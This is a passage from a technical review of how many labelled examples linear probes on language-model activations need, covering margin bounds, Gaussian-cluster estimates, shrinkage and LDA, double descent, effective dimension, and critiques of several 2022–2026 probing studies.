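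The margin view also has a worst-case lower bound. According to Hanneke and Kontorovich, no method can guarantee an error below some fixed fraction of min(d, (R/γ)²)/n on all separable sources with margin γ. The smaller of d and (R/γ)² therefore determines how many examples a probe needs in the worst case, so a wide margin can keep that number low even when the hidden dimension is large.

### What spoils the margin

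The ratio R/γ depends on the longest activation vector, so a single large coordinate can inflate it. Suppose 4,095 of the 4,096 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the margin is 6.4. If the last coordinate is also small, R is about 64 and (R/γ)² is about 100. If it reaches 600, R rises to about 603 and (R/γ)² to nearly 8,900, more than twice the hidden dimension. The bound is then too large to be useful, even though the property is as easy to read as before.

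If the large coordinate has the same value on every prompt, subtracting the mean activation vector removes it without limiting the probe, since the offset b can make up the difference. If it is large on only one prompt in a thousand, using a bound based on the average squared length instead of the largest lowers 8,900 to about 109 in the example. For coordinates that are often large and vary between prompts, *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (2010) defines the γ-adapted dimension, the smallest k for which setting aside k directions leaves vectors whose average squared length is at most γ²k. In the example k is 98, with or without the large coordinate, because setting that coordinate aside takes only one direction. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, showed that a quantity of this type governs both upper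 and lower bounds on the number of examples for a particular source.

A more basic problem is that rescaling coordinates separately can change R/γ, although multiplying every activation by the same number does not. Researchers often standardise activations, giving each coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared length on the training set is then exactly d, the hidden dimension, so R is at least 64 in the running case and (R/γ)² is at least 4,096/γ². The margin therefore gives a smaller number than the dimension only if γ is greater than 1, the standard deviation of each coordinate.

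The margin changes with the units of the coordinates, so it describes the network and the preprocessing together. Rescaling the coordinates doesn't affect which labellings a linear probe can produce, but it does affect which probe the experimenter gets. This is because the SVM and the L2 penalty both favour short weight vectors, and what counts as short depends on the units.

Label noise harms the margin more directly. With fewer examples than coordinates, a separating plane will usually still exist after a labelling mistake, but it has to tilt to fit the mislabelled example and can end up very close to other examples. With more examples, there may be no separating plane, and a perceptron that cycles through the training set then never stops updating.

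Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a version of the mistake bound that tolerates noise. Choose any w of length 1 and any margin γ, and measure how far each example falls short of that margin, in units of γ. If these shortfalls add up to S, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √S)² mistakes. Suppose R/γ = 10, and 1% of examples carry the wrong label and lie at distance γ on the wrong side, a shortfall of 2 each. The average error over n examples is then at most

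2% + 2.83/√n + 100/n

It takes about 6,600 examples to get within five percentage points of the 2%, compared with 2,000 without noise. Noise adds the 1/√n term, which dominates once n is large. Mislabelled examples increase the number needed by more when they are further from the plane.

### A margin bound applied to language models

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, apply this theory to probes that detect demographic words, such as "man" or "woman", in the activations of six open language models. Their Theorem 1 is the Rademacher bound given above, with R replaced by ρ, the radius of the smallest ball that contains the activations. They also assume that the activations lie on a closed surface, possibly of many dimensions, whose curvature is everywhere at least κ > 0. This implies that ρ is at most π/√(2κ). The bound still depends on n in the standard way,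 and Hai and Li did not measure Λρ for any language model.

They go on to list conditions that they call necessary for a reliable probe, meaning one with an AUROC of at least 1 − ε. One condition is

n ≥ ((2Λρ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2))/ε)²

which they obtain by requiring the error terms in Theorem 1 to be at most ε. This makes it a sufficient sample size for keeping the true error within ε of the training loss. An upper bound cannot show that fewer examples would fail. Hai and Li describe the condition as what the training error needs to certify the true error, but even that is true only of this particular bound. At ΛR = 10 the formula gives 248,000 examples, while the SVM bound can certify a separating probe with 6,300. Their own results also contradict the broader claim. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the condition demands more than 9,500 examples even if Λρ is zero. Yet their probes reached a cross-validated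 AUROC of 1.000 on 680 sentences, for all six models and all four demographic attributes.

Hai and Li also measured how the gap between training and test AUROC shrinks as n grows. On logarithmic axes, a gap proportional to 1/√n has a slope of −0.5, so quadrupling the number of examples halves it. They fitted logistic regression to standardised activations from sentences, only 30% of which contained a demographic word. With their usual penalty (C = 1), the slopes for gender and race in the six models were between −0.06 and −0.12, typically −0.09. At that typical slope, halving the gap would take about 2,200 times as many examples. A stronger penalty (C = 0.01) gave slopes of −0.29 to −0.37, at which halving the gap would take roughly 7 to 11 times as many. In the paper's introduction, they nevertheless state that the gap follows the 1/√n law.

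Their explanation is that Theorem 1 holds for a fixed Λ, while the fitted probe uses a larger weight norm when n is small. They conclude that 1/√n is an upper limit and does not predict the rate for a flexible probe. The conclusion is right, but the explanation goes in the wrong direction, because a larger norm at small n would raise the bound there and make its slope steeper than −0.5.

A norm that grows with n would fit the results better. The other 70% of sentences had random labels, and training AUROC stayed near 1, so the probe was memorising random labels. By the earlier calculation, fitting n random labels with a margin of at least 1 requires a weight vector of length at least about √n/R, so ΛR/√n doesn't shrink as n grows. The random labels also kept test AUROC below about 0.755 in Hai and Li's model, so a probe with perfect training AUROC would have a gap between training and test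 AUROC of at least about 0.245 at any sample size. The stronger penalty limits memorisation, which would explain the steeper slopes.

Hai and Li pair the upper bound in Theorem 1 with a lower bound. For every learning method, there is some source on which the average excess error is at least a constant times √(d_B/n), where d_B is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. Both bounds shrink as 1/√n. Hai and Li say that they match, but the upper bound depends on Λρ and the lower bound on d_B, and nothing in the theorems makes Λρ proportional to √d_B. The lower bound also uses Gaussian clusters in a flat space, and Theorem 1 does not apply to these because they have no finite radius and no positive curvature.

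The lower bound is also too weak to matter at ε = 0.05. The constant in its proof is about 0.007, so the bound never establishes an excess error above 0.7 percentage points. The difficult source in the proof also changes with n, because its class means are √(d_B/n) apart, in units of the spread within each class. For n = 1,000 and d_B = 6, which is close to what Hai and Li measured in most of their models, this separation is about 0.08, and even the best possible probe misclassifies 48% of examples. Hai and Li measured separations between 8 and 40 with their template sentences.

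## The view that the strength of the signal sets the number

On this view, the number of labels a probe needs depends mainly on the separation s, the distance between the two class means in units of the spread within each class. The dimension and margin bounds hold for every source that meets their conditions, including sources built to defeat the learner. Here we instead assume a particular distribution for the activations and calculate the error a probe should have on average. The result is a prediction, not a guarantee, because real activations may not follow the assumed distribution. But it often lowers the estimate to hundreds or thousands of labels.

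### Two round clusters

If the activations of each class form a Gaussian cluster, and both clusters have the same standard deviation in every direction, the best possible probe separates them with a plane halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. Its error is Φ(−s/2), where s is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is about 16% at s = 2 and 2.3% at s = 4.

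An experimenter has to estimate the means from examples. For the mass-mean probe, with n/2 examples in each class, the error follows in four steps.

1. Averaging n/2 examples leaves an error with variance 2/n in each coordinate of each class mean. The probe's direction θ therefore equals the true difference between the means, of length s, plus noise with variance 4/n in each coordinate.
2. Over d coordinates, the noise has a squared length of about 4d/n. Random noise in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, so the squared length of θ is about s² + 4d/n.
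3. The score of a fresh positive example is above the halfway threshold by s²/2 on average. Its standard deviation equals the length of θ, because the cluster has standard deviation 1 in every direction.
4. The probe errs when the random part of the score outweighs s²/2, so

true error ≈ Φ(−(s²/2)/√(s² + 4d/n)) = Φ(−(s/2)/√(1 + 4d/(n s²)))

The factor 1/√(1 + 4d/(n s²)) is the cosine of the angle between θ and the true direction. In the running case with s = 4, reaching 5% error takes about 2,100 examples, and θ is then 35 degrees from the true direction. With s = 6, it takes about 200 examples, and θ can be 57 degrees off. At that angle, the noise component of θ is longer than the signal component, but the classes are far enough apart that the error is still 5%.

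When s is below about 3.3, no linear probe can reach an error of 5%, so the realistic aim is an error within five percentage points of the best linear probe's. The table gives both numbers for d = 4,096.

| s | Lowest possible error | Examples for 5% true error | Examples for 5 points of excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | impossible | 18,000 |
| 2 | 15.9% | impossible | 7,900 |
| 3 | 6.7% | impossible | 3,100 |
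| 4 | 2.3% | 2,100 | 1,150 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 200 | 190 |

The last column peaks at about 22,000, near s = 0.6. For weaker signals, even the best probe is so close to guessing that a poor one is not much worse. By comparison, the general rate for the agnostic case was 1.64 million examples times an unknown constant.

The number of examples is still proportional to d, as in the worst-case theory, but the multiplier is much smaller. Reaching an error of 5% takes about 0.5 examples per coordinate at s = 4 and 0.05 at s = 6, compared with 20 per coordinate for the hardest separable source. A wider model doesn't necessarily need more labels. If d doubles and s stays at 4, the number of examples doubles to about 4,300. But if the new coordinates carry as much signal as the old ones, s² doubles too, and about 520 examples are enough.

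### Unequal spread

The points in real clusters spread more in some directions than in others, and their coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix Σ describes both. The best direction for separating the classes is then Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means, and the separation along it is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). This method is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

Suppose the property shifts one coordinate by 2 and leaves a second one unchanged. Both have standard deviation 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.8. The mass-mean probe gives no weight to the second coordinate, so its separation is 2 and its error can't fall below 16%, however many labels it is trained on. But the second coordinate predicts most of the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first raises the separation to 3.3 and lowers the error to 4.8%.

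With 4,096 coordinates, LDA requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. The estimated matrix has no inverse with 4,097 or fewer examples. With slightly more, an inverse exists, but some directions appear to have almost no variance by chance, and LDA gives them very large weights. A standard approximation for Gaussian classes multiplies s/2 in the error formula by √(1 − d/n). At s = 4, reaching an error of 5% then takes about 14,800 examples. If the clusters are round, the correction brings no benefit, and LDA needs seven times as many examples as the mass-mean probe.

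Shrinkage is a compromise between the two probes. It replaces the estimated covariance Σ̂ with

(1 − a)·Σ̂ + a·v·I

where v is the average variance of a coordinate, I is the identity matrix and a is between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 gives the mass-mean probe and a = 0 gives full LDA. Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 for choosing a from the data.

The L2 penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect. When λ is very large, the weights are so small that the probe assigns every example a probability close to one half. With balanced classes, w is then approximately θ/(8λ), which points in the same direction as the mass-mean probe. Reducing λ lets the fit use more of the covariance and more of the noise in it.

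In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared these options on probes that distinguish factual from hallucinated answers. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and three datasets of prepared answers, and averaged the results over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
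| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| The same, after whitening | 0.790 |

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance and separation s, AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), so the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 corresponds to an increase in separation from about 1.4 to 2.4 and a fall in the lowest possible error from 25% to 12%. Shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between the first and fourth rows, so Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal's apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating the covariance. The activations were not exactly Gaussian in any of the nine combinations, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

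Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This requires the inverse square root of the covariance, which these data were poorly suited to estimating. With five-fold cross-validation, the training sets had about 3,300, 4,700 and 16,000 examples, and the activations had 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. The smallest estimated variances are least reliable when the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates, as it was in two of the three datasets. Whitening amplifies the directions with the smallest estimated variances the most, and the penalty then applies equally to them and to the rest.

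Lee and colleagues found that removing the mean-difference direction from the activations lowered AUROC to 0.499, which is chance, and they describe this direction as necessary. This result doesn't show whether the other directions help, because the removal leaves the two classes with the same mean, and a linear probe then has almost nothing left to use. In the two-coordinate example above, the second coordinate alone also gives chance performance, but adding it to the first cuts the error from 16% to 4.8%.

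Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar ordering in *RAPTOR*, which measured accuracy instead of AUROC across six models and six datasets. RAPTOR is a logistic probe whose L2 penalty is chosen on validation data. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, it averaged 86.6%, 3.1 points above logistic regression with a fixed, weak penalty and 4.0 points above the mass-mean probe. So with a poorly chosen penalty, logistic regression beat subtracting the means by less than a point.

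### Unpenalised fits near n = d

More labels can make an unpenalised probe worse. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derive exact errors for a related case, in which least squares predicts a numerical label from m directions of the activations. The error due to noise is the noise variance multiplied by

m/(n − m) when n > m, and n/(m − n) when n < m

With all 4,096 directions, this factor is 1 at 2,048 examples, about 42 at 4,000, about 39 at 4,200 and 1 again at 8,192. This rise and fall is called double descent. Near n = m, the fit has just enough freedom to match every training label, including the noise, and it often needs very large weights to do so. With fewer examples, many solutions fit perfectly, and least squares gives the one with the smallest weights. However, at 2,048 examples the fit also misses half of the true direction's squared length.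 A suitable L2 penalty removes the peak.

Unpenalised logistic regression has a different threshold, because it has no finite solution while some plane separates the training examples. With random labels, this lasts until about n = 2d, by Cover's theorem. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out what happens when the labels do depend on the activations. As n and d grow together, the probability that a solution exists jumps from 0 to 1 when d/n falls below

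h = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

for balanced classes. Z is a standard normal variable, and V is an example's position along the true direction, multiplied by its label. With no signal, h = 1/2, which agrees with Cover. A stronger signal makes h smaller, because well-separated classes remain separable for longer. The covariance doesn't matter as long as it has an inverse, since an invertible linear map turns one separating plane into another. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the jump occurred where Candès and Sur predicted. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of distributions and to models other than the logistic one.

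For two Gaussian classes, V has mean s/2 and variance 1, and the threshold is about n = 3.7d at s = 2 and n = 21d at s = 4. In the running case, that is about 15,000 and 85,000 examples. At s = 4, however, the mass-mean probe has an error of 5% with 2,100 examples. The threshold is therefore a minimum only for fitting without a penalty, not for probing in general. Gao and colleagues favour a penalty because labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable.

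### Effective dimension

The hidden dimension overstates the difficulty when a few directions hold most of the variance. Repeating the four steps for the mass-mean probe with unequal spread gives the same formula, with s measured along the mean difference and d replaced by

d_eff = (sum of the squared variances of all directions) / (variance along the mean difference)²

This equals d when the clusters are round. Suppose instead that 100 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 3,996 have 0.1, and that s = 4.

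- If the mean difference lies along one of the 100 large directions, d_eff is about 100, and about 50 examples give an error of 5%.
- If it lies along one of the small directions, d_eff is about 1 million, and the same error takes about 525,000 examples. The signal is just as clear relative to the noise in its own direction, but noise from the large directions swamps it.

If the covariance were known, LDA would need about 2,100 examples in either case. Estimating the covariance doesn't require labels. The covariance of all the activations includes the difference between the classes, but this changes only the length of LDA's weight vector, not its direction. An experimenter could therefore estimate the covariance by running the model on many unlabelled prompts, and use the labelled examples to estimate the two means.

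Neuroscientists developed much of this theory to explain how brains learn new categories from a few examples. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derived an error formula of the same type for the mass-mean probe. It measures dimension by the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports that the formula matched the errors of probes trained on one, two or five examples per class, for pairs of object categories in the image network ResNet-50. The formula also agreed with recordings from monkey visual cortex.

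Li and colleagues conclude that a higher dimension makes learning from few examples easier. This seems to contradict the formula above, but they hold the total variance constant, so spreading it over more directions leaves less noise in each. If each direction keeps its variance, as in the round clusters, every additional direction adds noise. In both cases, the penalty for dimension disappears as examples accumulate, but noise along the signal direction sets a lower limit on the error that more labels cannot remove. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) also draws this distinction.

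An effective dimension is meaningful only when its definition is stated. In the example with 100 large directions, d_eff is either 100 or 1 million, depending on where the signal lies. The participation ratio is 195, and the effective rank, another common measure, is 521. Both of these are computed from the variances alone, so they don't depend on whether the signal is in a large direction or a small one.

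### Discarding directions

If most directions hold only noise, removing them before fitting should reduce the number of labels needed. Njaradi and colleagues analyse a method that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the m directions of greatest variance in an unlabelled sample, then fits a linear model to the labelled examples using only those directions. They assume the unlabelled data have variance 1 in every direction except one, which has a larger variance.

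The best m depends on the number of labelled and unlabelled examples. With few unlabelled examples, PCA can't find the special direction, so keeping every direction works better. In the running case, a direction with variance 2 among directions with variance 1 becomes detectable only after 4,096 unlabelled examples. With many unlabelled examples and few labels, keeping very few directions works best if the task depends on the special direction. With many labels, discarding directions again helps little. In some of these conditions, an extra unlabelled example reduces the error more than an extra labelled one.

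Njaradi and colleagues then tested the idea by classifying the sentiment of film reviews with Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. With 2,000 labels, the checkpoints with more training did best with fewer directions, and with larger labelled sets it was best to keep nearly all of them, as the theory predicts. Deliberately corrupting the labels also lowered the best m. But with only about 100 labels, where the theory might suggest keeping very few directions, the best m was high again. They attribute this to the sentiment signal being poorly aligned with the directions of greatest variance.

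Choosing directions by variance has a general weakness, which is that it can miss the difference between the classes. In the data of Lee and colleagues, the difference between the class means accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe on the five directions of greatest variance had an AUROC of 0.795. A probe on five directions from partial least squares, which uses the labels to choose directions and starts with the mean difference, reached 0.926.

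The theorem in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* has the same limitation. It concerns the top k directions of the average of xxᵀ over activation vectors x, a matrix that does not involve the labels. A probe restricted to those directions is stable if n is at least of the order of

ln d / gap²

where the gap is the difference between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues, which measure the average squared activation along each direction. This appears to make the number of examples almost independent of the hidden dimension, since ln 4,096 is only 8.3. But the formula treats the greatest length of an activation vector as a constant. When each of 4,096 coordinates has a typical size of 1, the squared length is itself 4,096, and the dimension comes back through that constant. The condition is also sufficient without being necessary, so a small gap doesn't show that a probe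 will fail.

Using the labels to choose directions seems to help when labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues compared partial least squares, limited to three directions, with penalised logistic regression on all coordinates. The three-direction probe was better with 200 or fewer labelled examples, and the full probe was better with 500 or more. This fits the theory, in which a few directions found from the means can be estimated from few examples but leave out the corrections from the covariance, which help only once there are enough examples to estimate them.

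### Testing the theory on language models

A mass-mean formula doesn't directly apply to penalised logistic regression, the probe most researchers use. The theory behind RAPTOR covers this probe when activations are Gaussian and labels depend on one true direction through a logistic function. Gao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem for the limit in which n and d grow in a fixed ratio. The theorem gives three equations that determine the lengths of two parts of the fitted weight vector, one along the true direction and one perpendicular to it. As with the mass-mean probe, accuracy then depends on the angle between the fitted and true directions. For a given signal strength, this angle depends only on n/d and the penalty, and the best penalty is usually moderate.

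Gao and colleagues tested this on real activations by varying the number of training examples, n, in 12 settings (two models, three datasets and two layers) and comparing the measured accuracy with a prediction inspired by the theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86. They take this as evidence that n/d governs accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because accuracy nearly always improves with more examples. Any prediction that rises with n would therefore show a strong rank correlation. The hidden dimension d was also fixed in each setting, so n and n/d always changed together. Separating their effects would require models of different widths with the same signal strength. In addition, the correlations used whichever penalty gave the best agreement.

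Data from Lee and colleagues allow a more direct check of the Gaussian model, at least along one direction. On their largest dataset, with 20,000 examples, the measured separations s along the mean difference were between 1.50 and 1.63. The formula Φ(s/√2) gives AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for these separations, and the measured AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.87. On TruthfulQA, with 4,135 examples, the formula gives 0.87 to 0.88, but the measured AUROCs were only 0.82. One possible reason is that measuring the separation on the same examples that define the direction overestimates it, and does so more when n is smaller.

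### Predicting when labels stop helping

An experimenter rarely knows s or the covariance in advance, so it would be useful to have a sign that further labels will bring little improvement. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, proposes the ratio

S = (effective rank of the within-class covariance) / (labelled examples per class)

The effective rank is e^H, where H is the entropy of the directions' shares of the total variance. It equals r when r directions share the variance equally. Gupta recommends stopping when S falls below 0.02, which means 50 examples per class for each effective direction. With an effective rank of 100 and two classes, that would be 10,000 labels.

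Gupta tested the rule on 49 classification tasks, nearly all with images, using unpenalised logistic regression. The features came from PCA on the raw data or from a pretrained image network, either CLIP or DINOv2. Across 492 cases in which the number of labels doubled, S had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the gain in accuracy. Much of this correlation arises because both S and the gain fall as the number of labels grows. After controlling for the number of labels, the correlation was 0.32, so effective rank adds some information about the gain beyond what the number of labels provides.

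The stopping rule was of little use. It fired in only 9 of the 492 cases, all two-class tasks with PCA features, and never for CLIP or DINOv2. All nine decisions to stop were right, because doubling the labels changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the same was true of 222 cases in which the rule did not fire, so it caught 4% of the unnecessary doublings. Gupta reports an overall accuracy of 75% for the rule, but the paper's counts give 55%.

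Rotating the features or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves S unchanged, but rescaling them separately can change it. Gupta's further claim that S is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the features is therefore wrong, and standardising the activations can change the rule's stopping point.

A deeper problem is that S does not depend on the strength of the signal. Two properties of the same prompts can have almost the same within-class covariance, and therefore the same S, but very different separations. For round clusters in the running case, doubling the labels from 2,140 to 4,280 reduces the error by 1.4 percentage points at s = 4 but by only 0.1 points at s = 6.

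## How many labels probes have needed in experiments

A learning curve plots a probe's score on fresh examples against the number of training labels, and the three views imply different curves. If the hidden dimension determines how many labels are needed, different properties at the same layer should need roughly the same number, and a wider model should need more. If signal strength determines it, properties with a strong signal should need few labels and those with a weak signal many, even at the same layer. The margin view also allows properties to differ, but it is harder to test with a learning curve, which doesn't show R/γ. In the experiments below, researchers often trained useful probes with fewer labels than the activation vector has coordinates, and the number needed depended more on the property than on the model's width.

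### Turning a bound into a dataset size

In 2022 the datasets commonly used for probing ranged from fewer than 200 examples to more than 100,000. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to choose the dataset size in advance. Their method is for experiments that make comparisons, such as testing whether the same kind of probe reads verb tense more accurately from one network than from another.

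1. Label a small pilot dataset, train a probe on each network and measure the gap g between their test accuracies.
2. Use g/2 as the tolerance ε in a bound on excess error, and solve for the number of training examples.
3. Add a validation set and a test set. In the experiments, each was a quarter of the size of the training set.

The bound in step 2 relies on the fact that a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible probes, F, is finite. Hoeffding's inequality covers any one of these probes. Adding up the chances of failure over all of them gives

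n = 2·ln(2F/δ)/ε²

This is the earlier formula for testing one finished probe, with δ/F in place of δ and ε/2 in place of ε. The tolerance is halved for the same reason as in the uniform convergence theorem. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸.

One experiment compared BERT with a copy damaged by 200 steps of training on scrambled text, on the task of detecting whether two words in a sentence had swapped places. A pilot with 256 training and 64 test examples showed a gap of 13.1 percentage points, for which the method's recommended training set was about 22,000 examples. Another experiment, on verb tense, compared BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The smallest pilot showed a gap of 3.4 points, and the recommended training set was about 325,000 examples.

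To check whether these numbers were large enough, Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same test examples. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. If the first classifier alone is right on b examples and the second alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Zhu and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly sampling from the test set and counting how often the result was significant, and they required a power of at least 0.8.

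All the recommended sizes passed this check, but so did much smaller datasets. For BERT and its damaged copy, 1,024 training examples and 256 test examples were enough. For BERT and GloVe, 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples were enough, but 1,024 test examples were too few. In both cases, the recommendations were about 20 times larger than necessary.

The recommended sample sizes were also unstable. Because n is proportional to 1/g², a small change in the measured gap can change n a lot. Pilots of different sizes led to recommendations between 158,000 and 4.6 million for BERT and GloVe. The 4.6 million came from one of the larger pilots, where the gap was only 0.9 points, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to some poorly fitted probes.

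The method also gives very large numbers when there may be no difference to find. For logistic regression against a small neural network on the swapped-words task, the recommended number ranged from 0.8 million to 7.8 million examples. Even with about 65,000 training examples, the test did not detect a difference between the two. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison "collapsed" and advise repeating the pilot to detect these cases.

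### Counting the probes

The preprint of the paper gives the number of possible probes as F = 2³² × (d + 1). That is roughly the number of probes with a single non-zero weight, since there are d + 1 weights to choose from and 2³² values to give the chosen one. But a linear probe can set all d + 1 weights independently, with 2³² choices for each, so the correct count is

F = 2^(32(d + 1))

In the running case, this raises ln F from about 30 to about 91,000. The table shows the effect on the number of training examples.

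| Case | Preprint | Correct count | Enough in the power analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4,096, ε = 0.05 | 40,000 | 73 million | – |
| BERT and damaged BERT | 22,000 | 7.9 million | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe | 325,000 | 115 million | 16,384 |

The mistake makes the bound almost independent of the hidden dimension, d. With the preprint's count, d appears inside a logarithm, so moving from BERT's 768 coordinates to 4,096 raises the number of labels required by only 3.5%. With the correct count, the requirement rises more than fivefold, in line with VC theory. The preprint's label requirements looked feasible only because its count covered a far smaller class of probes.

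The preprint also reports that the measured accuracies, apart from one outlier, stayed within the bound's margins. With the correct count, the margin for BERT is 72 percentage points even at 65,536 training examples, the largest size in the experiments. Almost any result would fall within it, so the agreement doesn't support the bound.

Using half the gap makes the method more cautious than it needs to be. A fitted probe can't do better than the best probe, so if the best probes for two networks differ by g, the fitted probe for the better network stays ahead as long as its own excess error is below g. Using the whole gap would divide the recommendations by four, but the 7.9 million would still be about 2 million.

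The power analysis doesn't depend on the count of probes, so the mistake leaves it intact. It also leads to a simple rule. Let q be the share of test examples on which exactly one of the two probes is right. A power of 0.8 at the 5% level then takes about

n = 7.85·q/g²

test examples. If q is 20%, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 630 examples, and detecting 3.5 points takes about 1,280. The second number is consistent with the result for BERT and GloVe, where 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough.

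The experiments needed about 7,000 times fewer examples than the corrected bound requires. This is partly because the bound limits how far each fitted probe can be from the best linear probe, whereas McNemar's test shows only that the two fitted probes differ in accuracy. Both probes might still improve a lot with more training labels, perhaps by different amounts.

### The same layer, different properties

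Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give a much broader set of learning curves. They trained probes on 113 two-class tasks, including whether a place is in Italy, whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. The probes used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where d = 3,584. They used 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples.

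Kantamneni and colleagues treat 1,024 balanced examples as enough for the probes to converge, although that is only 0.29 examples per coordinate. They compared five methods, and logistic regression with an L2 penalty was the most accurate on the largest number of tasks. The other methods included small neural networks and logistic regression on at most 100 principal components.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether sparse autoencoders help with probing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. The lists in this study had between 16,000 and 1 million features. For each task, the researchers kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted a probe to those alone.

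The experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues also tests the dimension view, although they did not design it to. If probes needed so many labels because of the number of coordinates, cutting 3,584 coordinates to 16 should help most when labels are scarce. They compared choosing the best method from the ordinary ones alone with choosing from a set that also included the sparse probes, using validation data to choose in both cases. Averaged over the tasks, adding the sparse probes brought no meaningful improvement at any training-set size.

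This test doesn't isolate the effect of reducing the dimension, because picking 16 features out of many thousands also uses up information in the labels, and the discarded features may carry part of the signal. The penalty in ordinary logistic regression also limits the harm from unused coordinates. But Lee and colleagues found that a three-direction probe had an advantage with 200 or fewer labels, so whether reducing the dimension helps seems to depend on how the directions are chosen.

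Scores varied widely between properties, even with the same model, layer and hidden dimension. With up to 1,024 labels, the best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.989 for whether a place is in Italy and 0.782 for whether a headline dates from the Obama administration. For grammaticality, a single feature reached 0.76. A theory in which only d and ε determine the number of labels cannot explain these differences, although it can still be correct as a worst-case limit.

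Some of the differences come from the labels. The grammaticality task uses CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that linguists have judged acceptable or not. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the original labels. If many of those labels are wrong, even a probe that has learned grammaticality perfectly would disagree with many of them. Its learning curve would level off well below a perfect score, and more labels of the same quality would not raise that limit.

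A steep learning curve can also mean that the probe has learned a shortcut. When the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's text was more likely to end with a full stop, and the human text with a space. A probe needs few labels to learn such a pattern, but the curve then measures how easy it is to read punctuation from the activations.

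### The same labels, different widths

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They used 500 labelled pairs and activations from three layers near the middle of each model. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained the language model itself on those.

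The models ranged from Qwen 3 0.6B, with d = 1,024, to Qwen 3 14B, with d = 5,120. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, probe accuracy was between 57% and 62%. Accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the model. For the smallest model, it was 57.7% on HH-RLHF, 62.1% on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and 75.3% on a third, Nectar.

This fits with signal mattering more than width, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width, because a larger model may also represent preferences more clearly. The two-cluster formula from the previous section predicts that a stronger signal can offset the extra coordinates. A cleaner experiment would keep the same activations and add coordinates that carry no signal.

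The probes' low accuracy on HH-RLHF may reflect disagreement among annotators rather than a lack of labels. Galatolo and Beloucif report that human annotators agree on only about 63% of its pairs, so the probes may already have been close to the highest score possible. On Nectar, however, there was clearly room to improve, because fine-tuning the smallest model as a classifier on the same 500 labels reached 85.5%, ten points above the linear probe. It is unclear whether a linear probe could match that with more labels.

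Galatolo and Beloucif state that probe performance levels off after 500 examples. However, their curve measures the model trained on the probe's labels, not the probe's accuracy. It shows how often a language model judge rated that model at least as good as it was before the training. This rate was about 77% with 250 labels and 81% with 500, and it rose only slightly with 1,000. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so a rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The rise from 250 to 500 labels could therefore partly be noise, and the curve can't show exactly where the gains end.

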